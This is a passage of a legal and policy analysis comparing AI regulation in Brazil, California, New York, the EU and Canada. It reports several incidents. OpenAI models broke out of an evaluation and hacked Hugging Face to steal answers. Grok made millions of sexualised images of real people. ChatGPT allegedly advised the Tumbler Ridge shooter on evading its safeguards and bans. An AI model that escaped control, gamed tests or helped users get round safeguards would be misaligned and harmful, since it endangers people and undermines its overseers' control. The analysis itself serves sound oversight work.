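Some of these bans would cover less than they appear to. The bill doesn't apply to systems developed and used only for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons would not bind the armed forces in most cases. The high-risk list includes profiling people to predict whether they will offend or reoffend, which looks very similar to what the third ban prohibits. A government agency with such a program could argue that the program was permitted, subject to the high-risk duties.

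Article 14 of Brazil's bill lists twelve high-risk uses, including recruitment, university admissions, essential services, medical diagnosis, driverless vehicles and border control. Several entries include a risk test. A driverless vehicle is high-risk only if it could seriously endanger people, and admissions software only if it is a determining factor in the decision. The recruitment entry has no such condition, so a tool that ranks 200 job applicants would be high-risk even if a manager read every application, as long as the ranking influenced the outcome. In South Korea, the same tool would probably not be classed as high-impact if the manager reviewed the applications carefully.

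The water plant controller is harder to classify. Brazil's bill covers safety devices in water supply if they are decisive and their use seriously endangers people and essential services. But the entry also refers to interruptions "in an illicit or abusive manner", which on one reading excludes accidental failures. South Korea's law simply lists drinking water, and classification then depends on how much harm the system could do.

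### Adding uses to Brazil's list

Under Brazil's bill, regulators could add high-risk uses without a new law. The country's data protection authority would coordinate the work, and regulators for sectors such as banking and health would draw up detailed lists. They would have to consider the probability and severity of harm, consult the public and analyse the effects of regulation.

A new use would have to meet at least one of ten criteria in Article 15. These include harm that is hard to reverse, a record of past damage, significant effects on vulnerable groups or children, and a high potential for systemic damage, for instance to cybersecurity. The list covers both anticipated and realised impact. Another criterion weighs a system's risks against its safeguards and expected benefits, which partly addresses the complaint Ebers made about the EU's act.

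A system would need to meet only one criterion to qualify, so regulators would have wide discretion. Almost any system that many children use could qualify. A firm that disagreed with the classification could submit its preliminary assessment and ask the regulator for a lighter class.

### General-purpose systems with systemic risk

Brazil's bill requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to carry out the preliminary assessment that is optional for others, and to include systemic risk in it. The bill defines systemic risk by a system's possible negative effects on the fundamental rights of individuals or society. It sets no compute threshold, so it could cover small models that do a lot of damage, including some that the Korean law misses.

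If the developer finds systemic risk, Article 30 requires it to test the system, reduce foreseeable risks and document those that remain before selling it. The developer must also summarise the system's training data and write instructions for users. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the system under an open-source licence.

The weakness is that the developer first judges whether a system has a "significant impact", and the term is loose enough to allow an optimistic answer. Regulators could overrule the developer, but they could also simplify or waive the duties. Much would therefore depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

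### How social-media algorithms left the list

Earlier versions of Brazil's bill classed algorithms that recommend social-media content as high-risk. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was responsible for the text, removed them from the high-risk category during negotiations before the Senate vote of 10 December 2024. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes related changes that make this decision hard to reverse.

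Gomes removed risks to democracy, free expression and the integrity of information from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. He also added Article 77, which leaves the use of AI to moderate and recommend content to separate legislation. Article 77 probably matters more, because without it regulators could have put recommendation algorithms back on the high-risk list for their effects on children. The bill also no longer requires developers of generative AI to reduce risks to information and free expression.

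Gomes said the change was needed to guarantee freedom of expression. This is a serious argument, because a regulator with power over recommendation algorithms could influence what people read. Sookman argued similarly in Canada, where the government had put the same use on its list. But an argument for regulating these algorithms in a separate law doesn't show that they pose little risk.

The bill still requires firms to report serious incidents that violate the integrity of information or harm the democratic process. Firms might therefore have to report such harm after it happened, but regulators could not cite the risk of such harm as a reason to add a use to the high-risk list.

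In the same weeks, Gomes also removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. He kept rules that would require payment to artists whose work is used to train AI, after well-known musicians and actors campaigned for those rules. He rejected another senator's amendments to delete the copyright rules and the remaining protections for workers.

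Zanatta and Rielli are not neutral, because their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped the committee of jurists that drafted the original bill, and they supported the final text despite the cuts. Still, new evidence about harm can't easily explain the sequence they describe. The risks of recommendation algorithms didn't change in the first week of December. The senators needed a text that enough of them would vote for, and they bargained over the contents of the risk list to get one.

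### The Chamber of Deputies and the bills of 2026

The bill has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill, had not finished his report (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first, since any changes by the deputies would send the bill back there. In late August, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the deputy in charge. The Chamber does not appear to have voted by early December.

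Its science committee has meanwhile approved narrower bills. One would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Another would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports.

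Two broader rivals date from February 2026, and Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) summarises both.

| | Bill 2338/2023 | Bill 704/2026 | Bill 762/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Lists of banned and high-risk uses, plus systemic risk | Principles for AI in general, above all fighting corruption and inequality | Special rules for "high-impact or critical" systems |
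| Assessment | By the firm, with a fuller one for high-risk systems | Social impact assessment | AI impact assessment |
| Certification before operating | Not generally required | Not a central feature | Required, along with registration of the business |

Bill 704 would do little to classify AI systems. It lists uses to encourage, such as searching public contracts for signs of fraud, and would ban systems that reinforce inequality. That ban could cover many tools, since a lender's software may reproduce existing inequality just by accurately predicting who can repay.

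A system's class would matter much more under Bill 762 than under the Senate's bill. A firm with a high-impact system couldn't operate in Brazil until the data protection authority had certified it. In consumer markets, the firm would also be liable for failures even if it had taken every precaution. Brazil's consumer code already makes suppliers liable for defective services without proof of fault, so the liability rule adds less than it seems to.

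Certification would let an outsider check a dangerous system before anyone used it, which the Senate's optional self-assessment can't guarantee. But if the high-impact category included a harmless tool, its maker would have to wait for approval as well as fill in forms. Firms would also have a stronger reason to claim their products aren't high-impact, because this could save them months of delay.

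## California and New York State rules for frontier developers

The duties that California and New York impose on developers of frontier models do not depend on how customers use the models, whether to rank job applicants or to find recipes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

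Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the state sue those that did not. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the controversy over that bill helped shift later state bills from liability to transparency. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

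### Who counts as a frontier developer

SB 53 has one test for the model and another for the company. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. South Korea uses the same threshold, and the EU's is a tenth of that. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, so some duties can begin before the model exists.

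Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer's computation total should include generating artificial training data, runs that fail and restart, and experiments that add nothing to the model. SB 53 doesn't settle these questions, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work.

SB 53 also may not cover models that pass between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company acquires it and adds 2 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the threshold for a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass that threshold. On a strict reading, neither company qualifies, so nobody has any duties for this model. A court could avoid that result by attributing the first company's computation to the second.

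The second test is the $500 million revenue line, above which a frontier developer counts as "large".

| Under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
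| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row weakens the first three because SB 53 requires smaller developers to report critical safety incidents but sets no fine if they don't.

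A large developer decides in its framework which capabilities could make a model a catastrophic risk and which safeguards to apply. The state therefore sorts models by compute, and each large developer then sorts its own models by a standard it wrote. The developer also decides how much an updated model must change before it needs a new report. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

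### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The frameworks have to address *catastrophic risk*, which SB 53 defines with numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

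- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This is mainly a test of anticipated impact, and probability matters only through the words "foreseeable and material". Serious injuries to 51 people would meet the threshold, but 50 deaths would not. A California State Assembly analysis of a July 2025 draft put the threshold at 100 deaths, and the act gives no reason for the choice of 50 people. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value doesn't count.

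The list of conduct excludes some very large harms. Suppose a frontier model controls a water plant and poisons 10,000 people through an ordinary mistake. It hasn't helped with a weapon, attacked a computer or evaded anyone's control. A person who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder or assault, since those crimes generally require intent. The accident would therefore probably fall outside the definition, even though it harmed 200 times as many people as the threshold.

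### Three thousand ransoms

The words "single incident" matter most when a model contributes to many small harms. Suppose criminals who don't know each other use one frontier model to attack 3,000 small businesses over a year. Each criminal picks a target and leaves the model to break in, lock the files and demand money. Each business pays $400,000.

3,000 × $400,000 = $1.2 billion

The total exceeds the $1 billion threshold, though each ransom is only 0.04% of that threshold. SB 53's list of conduct includes both cyberattacks and extortion. But 3,000 attacks by unrelated criminals wouldn't ordinarily be called a single incident, so SB 53 doesn't treat the loss as catastrophic, and the developer doesn't have to report it on that ground.

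If one agent had attacked all 3,000 businesses in a weekend through the same software flaw, the state could argue that this was one incident, and the developer would argue that it was 3,000. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide, and the classification of a $1.2 billion loss would depend on how the attackers had organised themselves.

The restriction exists because a model with hundreds of millions of users will play some part in many separate harms, and a rule that added them all up would eventually class nearly every popular model as catastrophic. The legislature could have counted only harms with a common cause, or only those within one year, but it left out accumulated harm altogether.

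The developer would still have some responsibility for the model in this example. A model that can rob 3,000 small businesses on its own might also be able to cripple one large target, and a large developer has to assess that risk under its framework. But the rules leave a gap in reporting, because the state wouldn't learn about the attacks from the developer as they added up.

Deleting "single incident" would still leave out some accumulated harms. If bad medical advice from a chat assistant seriously injured 1,000 people, the developer could still point out that medical advice isn't on the list of conduct.

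### Incidents a developer must report

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*. A frontier developer must report any such incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

| Incident | Harm needed before the duty applies |
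|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from that risk |
| The developer loses control of the model | A death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

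Three of the four reporting rules depend on actual impact. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though that is when the state could do most about it. The fourth rule, on deception, applies before anyone is harmed, but it doesn't cover deception in a test designed to provoke it. Without that exception, developers would have a reason not to run such tests.

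In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), two lawyers compare the incident with each of the four definitions. The first three don't apply because nobody was hurt. The fourth requires deception, and the models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means they could find to finish the task. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and not their honesty. The hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited.

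Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, is more certain that no state's law required a report. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California agreed the incident fell below SB 53's threshold.

The trigger also depends on whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, which may be clear only after the investigation that a report is meant to start. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no harm follows, along with unexpected events that reveal a new dangerous ability or a failed safeguard. They would also ask for more detail in each report, which now needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies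 and whether it involved internal use.

### Models used inside the company

SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. Its duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model has been released. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

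The word "any" lets the developer decide how much to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less when its reporting duty depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum. The public can't check the assessments, because the summaries are confidential. A company that keeps a model in-house, or shares it only with outside testers, doesn't have to publish the report that accompanies a release.

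### Where New York differs

New York's original test combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the test with California's. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident as California's law does. New York's law would therefore not cover the 3,000 ransoms either. The two laws differ mostly in how the state supervises developers.

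| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement at least every two years and share the office's costs |
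| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this act |
| Academic research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited New York universities |

New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders will at least know which companies accept that the act applies to them. Nobody can tell this about companies under New York City's law on hiring tools.

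The power to write rules may be the most important difference. New York's office can require additional reports that would promote safety and transparency, so it might be able to ask about near misses like the Hugging Face break-in without a new law. A developer might object that the legislature chose to require reports only of critical safety incidents. California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit the technology, but only the legislature can change them. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can itself amend the compute threshold.

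### The argument for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour rules for firms partly because some dangers come from how a company's activities combine. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains such information. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the two together could be, and a rule that only required assessing models one at a time would miss this danger.

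Some writers compare AI developers with banks. A drug's maker normally can't make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Chat assistants are closer to financial products because their safety depends on the developer maintaining monitoring and security every day.

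Regulating companies also has practical advantages. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update the test less often. And if a company must disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

SB 53 only partly follows this advice. Its duties concern the company's conduct, but they apply to companies that train a large model, and some reports still depend on whether a model is new or substantially modified. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such a mixture as a possible intermediate step, but would prefer a test such as spending $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The two tests give different results for these four invented companies.

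| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | SB 53 | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| Start-up with rich investors | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | $2 billion | Smaller frontier developer | Covered |
| Retailer running many mid-sized models | 6 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
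| Small firm with an efficient, capable model | 5 × 10^24 | $30 million | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered |

A start-up can train a model three times the size of the threshold and still need no safety framework until its annual revenue passes $500 million, which shows the weakness of revenue as a measure.

A company could try to avoid either test by splitting itself into smaller companies. SB 53 prevents the simplest version of this by counting affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts already know how to deal with such schemes, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

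### Small firms and common harms

Neither test covers the small firm in the last row. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. For now, SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating the largest developers will not be enough, and say they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

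A threshold for catastrophe also leaves out the harms that people are most likely to face. If a chat assistant ranks 200 job applicants unfairly, its developer has not breached any duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Leaving such harms to other laws is reasonable where those laws exist, as in Colorado, whose law deals with important decisions about people, but neither act covers the ones those laws miss.

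Other critics think the two laws require too little even of the companies they cover. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" but that safety would need verified compliance. ARI, a US group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments.

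AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. This is a good argument for requiring reports, but it counts against the present definition of an incident. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of evidence legislators needed, and they got it because two companies disclosed it voluntarily.

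### Enforcement and the proposals of November 2026

Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. New York's will follow in 2028.

California's attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, does not appear to have brought a case by early December 2026. In February, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its own framework. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who thought OpenAI was blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting a breach. The accusation remains unproven, but it shows how hard it is to enforce a standard that the developer wrote. It also fits the prediction in ARI's *Why SB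 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI and others to call for a stronger law. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

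The governor's office published the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and widen incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The revenue threshold would matter less because the standards would cover every AI company, and developers would no longer write their own standards. The recommendations are not yet law. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislature votes for urgency, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028.

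### Federal opposition

The federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI but does not appear to have overridden California's or New York's. A 2025 attempt to impose a moratorium on state AI laws failed. President Trump then issued an executive order aimed at limiting such laws, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A Justice Department task force is also targeting California's AI laws, according to Moses. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override these laws.

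SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

The federal government has also begun to restrict some models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". According to Lawfare, the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Developers can't know in advance which models the federal government will hold back, whereas the 10^26 threshold is written into the California and New York laws.

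## New rules written after the Grok images and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Hugging Face break-in led to proposals for tougher rules although it injured nobody, while two other sets of rules from 2026 followed events with many victims. In July the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, because the chatbot Grok had posted large numbers of such images on a social network the previous winter. In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots, four months after a ChatGPT user killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

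### How Grok came to post the images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a count of more than 4.4 million images over nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many users had asked Grok to undress real women and children.

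The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, have each estimated how many images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | 20,000 random images from 29 December–8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
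| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The figure for children is based on 101 images in the Center's sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters more, because the Center included people in underwear or swimwear. Even the lower total is far larger than earlier collections. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 at its peak in 2023.

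On 8 January X limited image requests to paying users, and a week later it stopped Grok's account from generating images of real people in bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's app and website still made sexual content in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

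X had a warning seven months before the flood of images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the tools behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok undressing women in public on X.

### The EU rules that already applied

In January 2026 the EU could use the Digital Services Act (DSA) against X, but not the AI Act. X is large enough to have the DSA's heaviest duties. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) cites Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok, and whether it had submitted a risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The risks "seem to have materialised", according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems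 under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The AI Act offered little protection against the Grok images. Annex III doesn't list altering photos for fun, so Grok's image tool wasn't high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems hadn't taken effect anyway. The rules for general-purpose models did apply, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them, and fake nudes are not among the four risks named in the Code of Practice. Under the narrow definition that Hacker and colleagues criticise, they may not count as a systemic risk. The Act's labelling rules, which also hadn't taken effect, would have required pictures to be marked as artificial, but that would have done little for the women in them.

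### What the EU banned

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the flood of Grok images, and its proposal did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament each added a version of the ban in March 2026. They reached a deal in May and signed the law on 8 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

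The ban adds two points to Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- It sells a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
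- It sells a system for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", needing no significant technical modification, and which lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

This ban is unusual because it has an exception for safeguards. A provider can't change its system's class under the high-risk list by making the system safer, whereas the legality of a general image tool under this ban depends on its safeguards. The exception rewards careful providers and lets the legislature avoid banning image generation as a whole. But an authority has to test a tool to find out whether it is illegal, because it can't tell from the advertising.

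The law also doesn't define how good the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but according to the preamble they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. If users make 1.8 million prohibited requests and a filter stops 99% of them, 18,000 images still get through. The provider and the victims would probably disagree about whether that filter is adequate. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so an early warning like the one in May 2025 would now have legal consequences.

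| System | Is the provider breaking the ban? |
|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photos, with no check on consent | Yes |
| General image tool that makes nudes of real people on request | Yes |
| The same tool with strong filters, which a user gets around once | Probably not, if the provider then fixes the gap |
| Tool that puts real people in bikinis without their consent | No |

The last row is awkward because pictures of people in bikinis were a large part of the Grok scandal. The preamble excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. Nobody knows how many of Grok's images the ban would have covered, since both estimates counted sexualised images, not illegal ones. For children, the ban uses an existing EU definition that centres on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs, so it may also leave out some swimsuit pictures. The wording is narrow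 because the European Union presents the ban as a limit on free expression that has to be closely tailored, and a ban on every unflattering edit would be hard to defend. Data protection and image rights may still help people the ban leaves out.

The ban also applies to deployers, but only those that use a system to make the prohibited material. A deployer is someone who uses AI in their work, so it is mostly criminal law that covers a person who uses AI at home to undress a neighbour in a photo.

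Providers that break the ban risk the AI Act's highest fines. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible on the day the ban began. That is too early to judge the ban, but there is reason to expect slow progress. According to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026), 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Commission has started with the companies that help people find these tools, and has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the tools from spreading.

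### What is known about Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five pupils at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. OpenAI said soon afterwards that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police, but OpenAI decided that the chats did not show a threat credible and imminent enough to report.

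Most of what the public knows about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the journalist Mark Follman, who published an investigation in the US magazine Mother Jones in September and a further article, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, in November. He reports that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's violent plans and explained how to get around its own safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave tips for avoiding another ban. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a later media report, which alleges that ChatGPT also gave advice about weapons.

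These remain allegations. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not disclose its sources, so outsiders can't check whether the excerpts are complete or typical. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman was still waiting for answers from OpenAI in late September. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting. Even a full transcript would not show whether the shooter would have attacked without ChatGPT.

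Whether OpenAI should have called the police is a separate dispute, and hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for violent talk and one of the users later attacks somebody. If it reports them all, the police receive the names of 9,999 people who would have done nothing, some of them novelists or teenagers showing off. Reporting only the 100 most alarming accounts would spare nearly all of those people but might leave out the attacker. OpenAI had already judged this account bad enough to ban, which makes its decision not to report it harder to defend. The real numbers matter a great deal here, but they are not public.

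### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, after years of consultation on online harms. The part that drew the most attention is a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, so not all of the bill is a response to the shooting. The rules for chatbots are newer and address the kind of conduct alleged in Tumbler Ridge.

The bill covers AI chatbot services, which AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026) paraphrases as services that respond conversationally, can simulate a sustained human-like relationship across sessions, and generate output that their developers haven't fully determined in advance. This definition fits companion apps and general assistants that remember their users, but it fits less well when an assistant starts afresh each time. A company might escape the definition by removing the memory, even though one long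 conversation can do a lot of harm. Mehta's *Who controls the chatbot?* (2026) also finds that coverage depends on how the service is built.

All regulated services would have to protect children and publish safety plans. Chatbot operators would also have a *duty to act responsibly*, which the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* divides into three parts:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, which comes in seven kinds, including incitement to violence and content that induces a child to self-harm
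- take emergency measures in crisis situations
- reduce the risk that the chatbot engages in harmful behaviour

Torys (2026), a law firm, lists what counts as harmful behaviour. A chatbot must not pose as a human. It must not pose as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and give advice that a user could reasonably rely on. It must not manipulate users into an emotional attachment that draws them away from other people or from reality. It must not encourage suicide, self-harm or acts that could cause death or serious injury. If the reports about Tumbler Ridge are accurate, this last behaviour is the closest match.

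The crisis protocols would apply to self-harm, suicide and violence. According to the guide site refdesk.ca (2026), a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to crisis services. That could help a person in despair, but it would probably do less to stop someone who has decided to kill and has learned to present the plan as fiction. The government's summary of the bill includes no duty to tell the police, a step OpenAI considered and rejected.

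Two experts Ridder quoted in June called the bill a good first step. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada thought its effect would depend on details still to be worked out. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The rule on manipulation covers flattery that encourages emotional attachment, but may not cover a chatbot that agrees with a dangerous idea without encouraging such attachment.

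The bill was still at first reading when Parliament rose for the summer on 19 June. It does not appear to have become law by early December.

### Whether AIDA would have changed anything

AIDA's seven high-impact classes didn't include ordinary conversation, but its amended text would have covered ChatGPT as a general-purpose system. Its duties for such systems were broader than those in Bill C-34 because they covered any reasonably foreseeable use. AIDA's duties didn't depend on whether a chatbot can simulate a relationship or on a list of bad behaviours.

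AIDA would also have been harsher after the shooting, since its shutdown duty could have forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline until it had better safeguards. OpenAI would surely have disputed that its existing safeguards had proved ineffective. But the duties described in the amendments would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about a particular user before the shooting, and Bill C-34 does not seem to require this either.

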